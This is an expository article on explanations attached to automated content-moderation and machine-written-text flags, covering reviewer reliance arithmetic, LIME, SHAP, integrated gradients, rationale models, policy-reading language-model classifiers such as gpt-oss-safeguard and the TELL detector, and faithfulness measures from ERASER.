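# Explanations for Automated Text Flagging and Their Effect on Trust and Error Detection

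## Flagging systems, their reviewers and what explanations are meant to do

Automated text flagging uses software to mark writing that probably breaks a rule, or that belongs to a category someone wants to watch. Social media companies use it to find hate speech, threats and scams. Universities, journals and conferences use it to find text that a language model wrote. The software is a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples how to label new text, and the label it attaches is a flag. A reviewer is a person who checks flags and decides what to do about them. Reviewers who work for a platform or an online community are also called moderators.

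Many systems now give a reason with the flag, such as highlighted words, a sentence or two of prose, or a note on which part of the post falls under which part of the policy. Researchers call all of these explanations. To find out whether explanations help, they have asked people how much they trust the classifier, counted how often people follow it, and checked whether people's decisions are right. One of these measures can rise while another falls, and a good deal of confusion comes from mistaking one for another.

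### The path of one post

A classifier might score a comment that insults a religious group at 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a violation is more likely. The score has no effect on its own. At Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers.

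A threshold determines which scores lead to action. Lowering it catches more violations but also flags more acceptable posts. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a design with two thresholds, in which software decides the cases at both extremes and people review the ambiguous ones in between. With illustrative thresholds of 0.4 and 0.95, the comment would go to a reviewer. Moving the thresholds further apart improves accuracy but takes more of reviewers' time, and in the paper's simulations, additional review eventually brings hardly any benefit.

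Meta's *How review teams work* describes reviewers judging posts one at a time from a queue. For each violation, the reviewer also records which policy the post broke, and Meta uses these records to improve its classifiers, according to *How technology helps prioritize review*. A wrong flag that a reviewer misses can therefore harm the post's author and add an error to the classifiers' training data.

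If the post comes down, the platform notifies the author, often with a reason (EU law requires one), and the author can appeal. Appeals also provide information about the system's errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, treats each successful appeal as the platform's admission of a wrongful removal. The number of reversals is then a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, however few authors appeal. In the paper's example, a platform with a declared error budget of 3% removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. It has missed its target unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were themselves mistakes. A low number of reversals doesn't show that wrongful removals are rare, since authors may have given up on appealing. And because the second review uses the same policy, training and tools as the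 first, both may misread a post in the same way, and the figures will not include that error.

People handle a shrinking part of this process. Meta reported in *How technology detects violations* (2023) that, for most kinds of violation, its technology found more than 90% of the content it acted on before anyone reported it. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) described a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which people would still write the policies, test the models and make high-impact decisions such as the final ruling on a disabled account. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had taken over half of all human review requests by mid-2026.

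Meta and its employees disagree about how well this is working. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the new systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly remove posts that users then struggle to get back. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since an average can hide bad results in particular languages. Agarwal and colleagues describe human effort as having moved from deciding cases to measuring quality, so a reviewer who reads an explanation may now be auditing a sample of finished decisions.

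### What classifiers flag and where they go wrong

A false positive is an acceptable text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a violating text that it misses. Whether a text is acceptable or violating depends on the rule the system enforces, and people who apply the same rule do not always agree.

Toxicity and hate speech are the most studied categories. Toxicity covers rude or disrespectful language. Hate speech is a narrower category of language that demeans or attacks people as members of a group, and it can be polite. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. The services relied heavily on words that name a group, such as "black". They wrongly flagged replies that argue against hate, slurs that members of a group have reclaimed,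 and posts that were merely about Black, Jewish, Muslim or LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate speech that avoided the usual vocabulary.

Classifiers tend to perform better on test collections than on real platforms because hate is much rarer on the platforms. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers annotated 540,000 tweets representing a full day on Twitter in September 2022. About 0.29% were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision (most flags correct) and high recall (most hate caught), and GPT-5.1, a leading language model of late 2025, reached high recall only with very low precision. Many of the false flags were on tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. Tweets that quoted hate to discuss it also drew false flags.

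Because hateful tweets are rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong in most of its flags. Suppose a classifier catches every hateful tweet and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 tweets, it would flag all 290 hateful ones and about 1,000 acceptable ones. More than three quarters of its flags would be wrong, even though it would classify about 99% of all tweets correctly. The real classifiers were still useful for sorting. Tonneau and colleagues found about half of the hateful tweets within the top 3.2% of scores, and they recommend using the scores to decide which tweets people should look at first.

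Illegal content is judged against statute rather than a platform's own rules. The same sentence may be lawful in one country and criminal in another, and its legality can depend on facts outside the text, such as whether a threat is credible or an offer fraudulent. A classifier that sees only the words can therefore miss illegal content and flag lawful content. For hate speech, the Twitter audit gives little sign of the pressure towards false positives that fines for leaving illegal material online would seem to create. After five months, 80% of hateful tweets were still online, and removal did not vary detectably with language, although German tweets fell under a law with fines of up to €50 million.

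Flags for machine-written text differ from other flags because they concern where a text came from, not what it says. A moderator can reread a comment to see whether it insults someone, but a teacher cannot settle who wrote an essay by rereading it. In the opinion piece *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, Goldbach (2026), a former developer of plagiarism software, complains that detectors produce a number but cannot show what they found. He also repeats a much-cited older result, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English writers.

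Current commercial detectors do far better on untouched human writing. Pangram, one of the best known, flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). But its false negative rate varied with the language model that had rewritten the abstract, and reached four in five for one model. Error rates also depend on which labels count as a flag. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero both offer a "mixed" label between "AI" and "human". In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" counted as AI use. GPTZero's rose only slightly with that change, but about tenfold when lower-confidence verdicts counted as well.

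Lightly edited text is harder still to classify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports tests on human-written abstracts polished by AI. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them, depending on the period the abstracts came from, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Those flags are errors only if the rules allow polishing. After a further rewrite meant to disguise machine authorship, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of the AI-labelled texts.

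### Who receives the explanation

Reviewers work through a queue of flagged posts and have little time for each one. A useful explanation points to the passage and the rule at issue, so that the reviewer can compare the two and disagree with the flag if it seems wrong. A description of how the classifier works would not help with this.

People whose posts are flagged already know what they meant, but not which rule was applied, which passage was flagged, whether a person reviewed it, or roughly what an appeal would have to show. They need this information most when the classifier gets the context wrong, as with a reclaimed slur, because they know the missing fact.

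Someone who reports a post wants to know what came of the report, and above all why the post is still up. A person may not have made that decision, since Meta says that its technology automatically decides whether to act on reported posts it can analyse. An explanation for this reader has to justify not flagging the post, which is difficult for methods that work by highlighting the words that support a flag.

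Developers need to see patterns across thousands of posts, and they need an accurate account of what the classifier used, even if it looks foolish. If the word "black" is repeatedly given as the reason for a flag, a developer has found a defect. But the same word highlighted in a single post may mislead a hurried moderator, who could take it as evidence of hate.

### Three claims for explanations

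People who recommend explanations usually claim that explanations make the system transparent, raise trust, or help people catch errors.

People have long demanded transparency in this area. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called for highly transparent automated moderation early in the pandemic, when platforms were rushing to adopt it. An explanation makes moderation more transparent only if it describes what the classifier actually used, and an explanation can be false even when it is fluent and sensible.

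The case for building trust rests on how users respond to moderation. Hartmann and colleagues summarise research finding that consistency, transparency and fairness are critical to users' trust, and that opaque decisions drive people away, especially those from marginalised groups. Platforms have an interest in being trusted, but more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and a questionnaire cannot establish whether it does.

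Helping reviewers catch errors is the most practical of the claims made for explanations, and the easiest to get wrong. An explanation might expose a mistaken flag by showing that the reason for it was bad. For example, a reviewer who sees that the classifier reacted to the name of a religion can overrule it. But any reason, even a bad one, might make a flag look well considered, so that the reviewer stops checking. Both effects are plausible, and both can occur in the same reviewer. An explanation that raises trust may even lead reviewers to catch fewer errors, if people who trust the classifier check it less.

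### Trust, reliance and being right

Trust is a person's attitude towards the classifier, usually measured by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how often the person's decisions follow the classifier's labels. Reliance depends only partly on trust, although researchers have often understood it as a consequence of trust, as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also matter. For example, a tired moderator may follow a classifier that he thinks is poor. Some studies report "intended reliance", a person's stated willingness to rely on a system, which is closer to trust than to reliance.

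Reliance in this sense does not measure whether the label was right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally defines reliance as the probability that someone follows the recommendation, and treats telling good recommendations from bad as a separate ability with its own losses. Overreliance means following the classifier when it is wrong, underreliance means overruling it when it is right, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

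Some researchers define overreliance more strictly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), it occurs only when a person first decides correctly alone, then switches after seeing wrong advice. This excludes people who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong, since the classifier did not mislead them. The objection is fair, but the stricter measure requires a decision recorded before the flag appears. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) observes that earlier studies tended to use a single decision made with the advice already in view. Moderators who see the flag and the post together also make only one decision, so the simpler definition fits their records.

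For a task with two labels, such as "violates" and "acceptable", the reviewer's accuracy follows from three numbers. Let p be the classifier's accuracy on the posts under review, a the share of its correct labels that the reviewer follows, and b the share of its wrong labels that the reviewer overrules. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

With only two labels, overruling a wrong one always produces the right one. (With a third label such as "mixed" it might not.)

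In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 80 of 100 posts correctly. A reviewer without explanations follows 90% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones. Explanations raise these rates to 95% and 80%.

| Out of 100 posts | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels followed | 72 | 76 |
| Right labels overruled | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong labels followed | 12 | 16 |
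| Wrong labels overruled | 8 | 4 |
| Decisions that agree with the classifier | 84 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

Agreement has risen by eight posts, but accuracy is unchanged. The reviewer now catches four of the classifier's twenty mistakes, down from eight. The classifier alone would have scored 80, so the reviewer adds nothing to accuracy in either column. To beat the classifier, a reviewer has to overrule more wrong labels than right ones.

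Accuracy alone can also mislead. A reviewer who cannot tell right labels from wrong ones and follows 84% of both kinds is correct on about 70 posts in 100. If explanations raise that rate to 92%, the reviewer is correct on about 75, despite being no better at telling them apart and catching fewer errors than before. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an intervention can improve decisions solely by making people follow more recommendations.

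That kind of gain depends on the classifier being right about most of the posts the reviewer sees, which may not be the case in a moderation queue. The imaginary hate-speech classifier described earlier was right about 99% of all tweets but only about 23% of the ones it flagged. If a reviewer sees only those flagged tweets, p is 0.23. The change in the table, from following 90% of right labels and 60% of wrong ones to 95% and 80%, would then cut the reviewer's accuracy from 51% to 37%.

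## How reasons for a text classification are produced

Some reasons are post-hoc, meaning that after the classifier produces a label, a separate procedure estimates what in the text led to it. Others are built in, meaning that one run of one model produces both the label and the reason. Post-hoc methods can work on classifiers that weren't designed to provide explanations, including commercial services that return only a score, but their estimates can misdescribe the classifier. Built-in reasons avoid the separate estimation step, but they can also be unfaithful, since a language model can write a sensible paragraph and then choose a label for other reasons. Both kinds of reason need to be tested separately for faithfulness.

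### Giving each word a score

Feature attribution is usually post-hoc. It scores each word for its influence on the label, and the reader sees the post with the high-scoring words coloured, sometimes next to a small bar chart.

The phrase "not stupid" shows what such a method has to cope with. Suppose that a toxicity classifier gives these (invented) scores:

| Words left in the text | Toxicity score |
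|---|---|
| neither word | 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.1 |
| "stupid" | 0.9 |
| "not stupid" | 0.3 |

This classifier handles negation fairly well. The word "not" has no effect on its own, but next to "stupid" it lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, which is below the 0.4 threshold for removal.

#### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which treats the classifier as a sealed box. LIME makes thousands of copies of the post, each with a random selection of words deleted, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which words are present. The weights of that simple model are the explanation. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit, because the simple model only has to be right about texts close to this one. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

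Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original post, z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of words still in that copy, and f(z) is the classifier's score for it. D measures how far z is from x, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as that distance grows. Capping the number of words with non-zero weights keeps the explanation short enough to read.

The classifier must run once for each copy. In 2016, running 5,000 copies through a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) took under three seconds on a laptop. For an image network, each explanation took about ten minutes.

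LIME proved useful for finding faults in classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The explanation of one prediction revealed a fault that the classifier's 94% accuracy on held-out messages had not. The words behind that prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

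The explanation also depends on choices that its reader never sees. Because words are deleted at random, two runs on the same post can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook, although Ribeiro and colleagues had considered the method fairly robust to it. The weights also depend on the value of σ. For "not stupid", a very large σ gives all four versions equal weight, and the best linear fit assigns −0.3 to "not" and +0.5 to "stupid". A very small σ makes the version with neither word almost irrelevant, and the weights become −0.6 and +0.2. So "stupid" has more influence than "not" in the first case and less in the second, although the classifier is the same.

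#### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to classifiers under the name SHAP. In a text classification, the words are the players and the classifier's score is the payoff.

A word's contribution is the average change in the score when that word is added to the text, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. "Not stupid" has only two orders. If "not" is added first, the score stays at 0.1, and adding "stupid" then raises it to 0.3. If "stupid" is added first, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and adding "not" then lowers it to 0.3.

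| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "stupid" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "stupid" | 0 | +0.2 |
| "stupid", then "not" | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Average | −0.3 | +0.5 |

The contributions sum to 0.2, which is exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.3. For a text of n words, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the contribution of word i, the sum runs over every set S of the other words, v is the score with only those words present, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

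Lundberg and Lee call the exact sum local accuracy. They also require that a missing word get no credit, and that a word's credit not fall if the classifier changes so that the word matters more. Among methods that explain a score as a sum of separate contributions, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. LIME can fail to meet local accuracy. Its equal-weight fit gave the same two contributions, −0.3 and +0.5, but the fitted model predicts 0.45 for "not stupid", where the classifier gave 0.3.

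If a platform highlighted only the words that raised the score, all in one colour, it would mark "stupid" and nothing else. Someone who reported the phrase and asked why it was still up would see a highlighted insult, which looks like a reason to take it down. They would not see that "not" had kept it up. A developer could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores negation, when "not" had cut the score by two thirds.

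A second colour for words that lower the score would show the −0.3, but that figure averages a case in which "not" has no effect with one in which it lowers the score by 0.6. A reader could easily conclude that "not" makes any post a little less toxic, because a list of separate word scores cannot show that one word's effect depends on another.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of word combinations doubles with every added word. A 30-word post has more than a billion combinations. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model to altered copies of the post, as LIME does, but derives the weights of the copies from the Shapley formula. Copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the words get the largest weights. The result is approximate when the method uses only a sample of the possible copies.

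Most classifiers can't process a text with a gap in it, so SHAP has to fill in any part it treats as absent. In theory it averages over what could have appeared there, but in practice the software uses a stand-in, and the choice of stand-in can change the contributions.

#### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents a method that introduces the whole text gradually, whereas LIME and SHAP delete words. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the method can increase those numbers smoothly from zero to their full values.

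The gradient measures how fast the score changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. Taken only at the finished text, it can be badly misleading. Imagine a score that rises as an input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. If the input is 2, the gradient there is zero, and the input gets no credit for a rise that it caused entirely. Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a neutral baseline (for text, usually all zeros), moving in a straight line to the real text, and adding up the gradients on the way:

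IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the classifier's score, x is the text, x′ is the baseline, and α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the text. The results sum to the text's score minus the baseline's score, a property they share with Shapley values.

In the example, let n and s measure how much of "not" and "stupid" is present, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). Suppose the score is 0.1 + 0.8s − 0.6ns, which reproduces all four scores in the table. When both words are fully present, the gradient is −0.6 for "not" and +0.2 for "stupid". Averaged along the path from 0 to 1, the gradients are −0.3 and +0.5, which equal the Shapley values.

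Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first, while Shapley values split it equally. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

The integrated gradients method needs only 20 to 300 calls to the network, but it requires access to the network's internals, so it cannot be used with a service that returns only a score. Because reviewers usually see the result as coloured words, they cannot tell from the screen which of the three methods produced it, or with what settings.

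Developers still offer word scores as a way to hold classifiers accountable. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (Rehman and Islam, 2026) presents a detector of machine-written text that scores individual tokens (words or pieces of words) so that teachers, journalists and moderators can audit and challenge its decisions. The detector classified 97.5% of its test texts correctly. The signs it picked up include academic phrasing and formal transitions. The scores can show an accused student which words affected the result, but many people write that way, so the highlighted words are weak evidence of who wrote the essay. The detector also processes only the first 256 tokens of a text, so its explanation can't cover the rest.

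### Classifiers that see only the words they select

Instead of guessing afterwards which words mattered, a developer can build a classifier that gets to see only a few of them. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A generator reads the whole text and selects some words, and an encoder predicts the label from those words alone. Nobody tells the generator which words are the right ones. It learns from a cost with two parts:

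cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The λ₁ term keeps the selection short. The λ₂ term favours unbroken phrases over scattered words, because every break adds two switches.

The reader sees an extract from the post. Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews, where the networks predicted separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For appearance, the best version selected 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance. An attention model, which weights words internally, reached 81% when it selected a similar share of words. Running the system takes little computation, one pass through each network, but the developer has to train the whole system this way and can't add the explanation to an existing classifier. *Boosting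 Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) applies the same design to pre-trained language models.

This design handles "not stupid" better than plain highlighting does. An extract containing only "stupid" would produce a score of 0.9 when the score for the whole text should be about 0.3, so the prediction error pushes the generator to include "not". The design guarantees that the encoder uses only the extract, but it doesn't explain why the generator, which processes the whole text, selects those words. In principle, the generator can determine the label itself and select words that signal it to the encoder.

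### Rules, changed texts and earlier cases

LIME's inventors later developed Anchor, which replaces word weights with an if-then rule, such as "if the post contains these two words, the classifier flags it". Anchor searches for a small set of words that, when kept in place, nearly always preserves the label while the rest of the text varies. The developer sets how often the label must stay the same, often 95% of the time. Among the rules it finds that meet this threshold, Anchor selects the one that applies to the most texts. The search can take thousands of calls to the classifier, and the number is hard to predict because rules close to the threshold need more samples.

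Unlike a word weight, a rule specifies where it applies, but its reliability depends on the variations used to derive it. In the toxicity example, again with a threshold of 0.4, both versions with "not" are acceptable, while only one of the two with "stupid" is. Anchor would therefore produce the rule "if the text contains 'not', it is acceptable". This rule holds for all four versions, but it would wrongly label "not only stupid but ugly" as acceptable.

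A counterfactual explanation shows a small change that would have altered the label. For "not stupid", the explanation would be that the classifier would have flagged the text without "not". Colouring the word "stupid" concealed this. Counterfactuals are especially useful to authors because they show what to change, but this also helps people who want to get abuse past the filter.

The amount of computation depends on how many edits the search tries. Testing every single-word deletion in a 30-word post takes 30 classifier calls, and testing every pair takes another 435. Deletion often leaves broken sentences, so newer systems tend to have a language model propose fluent rewrites, then run the classifier on each to check that the label changes. Many different edits may change the label, but the reader usually sees only one and isn't told that there were others.

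A system can also show earlier posts that resemble the one being classified, with the decisions reviewers made on them. The software turns each post into a list of numbers and looks up its nearest neighbours, which takes one pass through a model and a fast search. Moderators may find this natural because it resembles arguing from precedent. Unless the classifier itself decides by comparing cases, the neighbours are evidence about what the label should be but had no part in producing it. They can also be poor evidence, because a post that uses a slur and a post that complains about the slur share most of their vocabulary.

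### Policy text and tagged posts

The simplest kind of reason is a fixed text. The classifier assigns a category, and the software looks up the matching paragraph of the policy. This takes almost no computation and tells authors which rule they are supposed to have broken. But everyone flagged under that rule gets the same paragraph, so it can't show what in the post triggered the flag or help a reviewer tell a correct flag from a mistaken one.

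A structured explanation links parts of the post to parts of the rule. If the policy bans comparing a group of people to animals, the software marks one stretch of text as the target and another as the dehumanising comparison. Researchers have shown posts tagged this way to moderators at Snapchat. A reviewer can check each tag separately. If the "target" is a football club, the reviewer can reject the flag without weighing up the whole post. Most of the expense is in preparation, because someone has to break the policy into parts and then either annotate many posts to train a tagging model or pay for a language model that doesn't need those annotations.

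Tags may be built into the decision or added afterward (post hoc). If the software labels a post as hateful only when it has found both a target and a comparison, the tags are the reasons for the decision. If a second model adds the tags after the post is flagged, it is set up to find a target and a comparison, and it may find them where there are none.

### Classifiers that read the policy and write out their reasoning

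A free-text explanation gives the reason for a label in ordinary sentences. One way to produce one is to show a language model a post and its label and ask why the label applies. This works with any classifier, but the language model has no access to how the classifier chose the label. It writes an argument for the label it was given, and it can do this even when the label is wrong.

Since 2025, it has become common to use the language model itself as the classifier. In the older design, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it, developers label thousands of examples according to a policy, and the classifier learns from the examples, not from the policy itself, so changing a rule requires retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes the written policy and the post together, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a conclusion. In the version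 that mozilla.ai documents under the title *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy is supplied as the model's standing instructions, and the reply ends with the word VIOLATION or SAFE. A video game forum can ban talk of cheating by writing a paragraph about it in the policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplies ready-made policies for developers who don't want to write their own.

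The reader sees an argument that refers to the rule, which no word-scoring method can offer, but the argument may be unreliable. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it for labels that matched human experts' judgments. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) adds that the company put no direct training pressure on the reasoning text of gpt-oss-safeguard. The model therefore hasn't learned to produce reasoning that merely looks good, but it also wasn't trained to keep its reasoning accurate. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including policy language that doesn't match the policy supplied, so a reviewer who reads that a post breaks a certain clause should check that the clause exists.

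The labels were good but far from perfect. In a strict test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every one. In figures from October 2025, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard was correct on 46.3% of the test texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, then a leading general model, and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. OpenAI also found that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still do better.

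Written reasoning takes a lot of computing power because a language model generates text piece by piece. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power. The company therefore runs small, fast classifiers on everything and passes only selected content to the reasoning model.

#### Reasoning as a switch

Some models let the operator choose whether they reason before labeling a text. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model from NVIDIA, which reads a custom policy. Without reasoning, it takes about 33 milliseconds per text. At that speed, a LIME explanation that runs the model on 5,000 altered copies of a text, one after another, would take almost three minutes.

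Singh and colleagues found that the model's F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall, averaged 0.85 both with and without reasoning. The effect of reasoning varied widely between policies, however. It raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 under a policy for a game and lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for a film. The model must therefore label some texts differently when it reasons.

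A platform might flag posts with the model's reasoning turned off and turn it on only when an author appeals. The author then receives reasons from a second decision, made in a different way. If the second label matches the first, the explanation will look like an account of the original flag, even though the model wrote it only after the appeal.

*LPG* (2026) describes a compromise between long reasoning and no reasoning. The model always works out the intent behind the text first, then picks the policy items that seem relevant, assesses each, and gives a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". The numbered item is a minimal structured explanation, and a reviewer can look it up in seconds.

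#### Policy in, score out

Other recent systems take a policy as input but give no written reasons. In May 2026, ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools, welcomed one of them, CoPE-B-A4B, from the company Zentropi. It takes a long policy and a post, and returns a single token that means yes or no. ROOST argues that this is cheaper to run, since reasoning models produce hundreds of intermediate tokens for each decision. In October, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) described an emerging family of "decision models", which score a set of predefined answers without writing anything. PolicyLM scores several categories in one pass and is fast enough for live chat.

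A classifier that reads the policy therefore cannot necessarily explain how it applied it. However, such models could provide a simpler kind of reason with little compute. According to Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), the model answers many policy questions in a single pass with roughly constant compute. An operator could split a hate speech rule into questions (does the post refer to a protected group, does it compare that group to animals, is it quoting someone else?) and show the reviewer the answers. The reviewer could check each answer, though the answers would not show which words mattered.

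### TELL: a detector trained to annotate its evidence

Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, share Goldbach's complaint that detectors of machine-written text produce only a number. They imagine a professor who could not defend their software's "95% AI" verdict at a hearing. Their detector, TELL, marks passages as it copies out the text. It labels each marked passage "AI" or "human" and adds a short reason and a score. It also gives an overall verdict with a reason. Creo and Ranganath contrast this with post-hoc designs such as NOTAI.AI, which uses a language model to write up SHAP scores.

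TELL is a version of GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, trained in two stages. The first stage taught it the annotation format. GPT-5.5 produced up to 2,000 training examples by comparing human texts with AI-edited versions and annotating both. Another 316 came from people's comments on why they thought a text was human or machine-written, which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 attached to specific passages. After this stage, TELL could annotate but was a poor detector. In the second stage, it practised on texts from a pool of 9.2 million and received rewards for good output.

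During training, another language model, Grok-4.1-Fast, judged how credible each of TELL's annotations was. TELL earned a higher reward when the judge found its reasons credible and when the score beside a passage matched the judge's credibility rating. The score therefore reflects how convincing the annotation is likely to seem. Unlike a Shapley value, it does not measure how much the passage influenced the verdict. In some practice runs, the researchers also gave TELL the correct answer beforehand so that it would learn what a good annotation for that answer looks like. These methods train TELL to write plausible annotations, but none of the rewards depends on whether the verdict would have been different without the annotated passages.

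On 5,000 texts kept out of training, half of them machine-written, TELL had an AUROC of 0.927. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written text above a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The next-best detector, MAGE, reached 0.913. The gap was much larger at a threshold that flagged only 1% of human texts, where TELL caught 63.8% of the machine-written texts and MAGE caught 4.2%. An open model from Pangram caught 58.3%. Creo and Ranganath did not include closed commercial detectors in this comparison.

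They also compared TELL's annotations with human experts' comments on 200 texts, each of which had comments from five experts. Five language models served as judges. Each judge saw a TELL annotation and an expert's comment in random order and ranked them on concreteness, falsifiability, coherence, plausibility and grounding. TELL won 72.3% of the comparisons on average, ranging from 66.3% to 78.3% across the judges. But one judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the model that TELL was built from, and language models are known to favour text like their own. TELL's annotations were also about a quarter longer than the experts' comments.

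Creo and Ranganath used no human judges, which they attribute to their budget. The 72.3% therefore measures how language models judged the annotations, not whether a professor would trust TELL more, follow it more often, or accuse fewer innocent students.

The published examples suggest why those outcomes could differ. In one, a machine-written paragraph describes an after-school programme with 24 students, of whom 15 chose robotics, 12 debate and nine art, with nobody in more than one club. TELL's output cites the fact that the numbers don't add up. A teacher can quickly confirm this and may well take it as proof that a machine wrote the text, but it is weak evidence because students get sums wrong too. In another example, TELL correctly attributes the opening of a Harry Potter novel to a human, partly because the last sentence supposedly lacks a full stop after "Dudley". That reason is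 false, even though the label is correct, because the sentence continues after that word. Creo and Ranganath themselves warn that explanations can anchor people to a detector's answer even when it is wrong.

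## Tests of whether an explanation matches the classifier

Anyone with the novel can see that TELL's remark about a missing full stop is false, but a reviewer can't see whether a highlighted word influenced a label, because the classifier's workings aren't on the screen. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the classifier reached its label. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the reason given is the real one.

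When a language model justifies another classifier's flag to a moderator, it does so without access to what caused the flag. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's ratings can't measure faithfulness, because someone who could recognise a faithful explanation by reading it would already understand the classifier and wouldn't need the explanation.

An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful to the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the wrong labels, but the highlights wouldn't describe anything the classifier did. Tests of faithfulness therefore leave out human opinion. They change the text in a way that should affect the classifier's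 output if the explanation is true, then check whether the output changes as expected.

### Deleting the highlighted words, or everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures that many later papers use. Let m(x) be the classifier's confidence in the label it gave to text x, let r be the highlighted words, and let x \ r be the text without them. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

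sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness is how much the classifier's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how much it drops when only the highlighted words are kept, so a low value is good.

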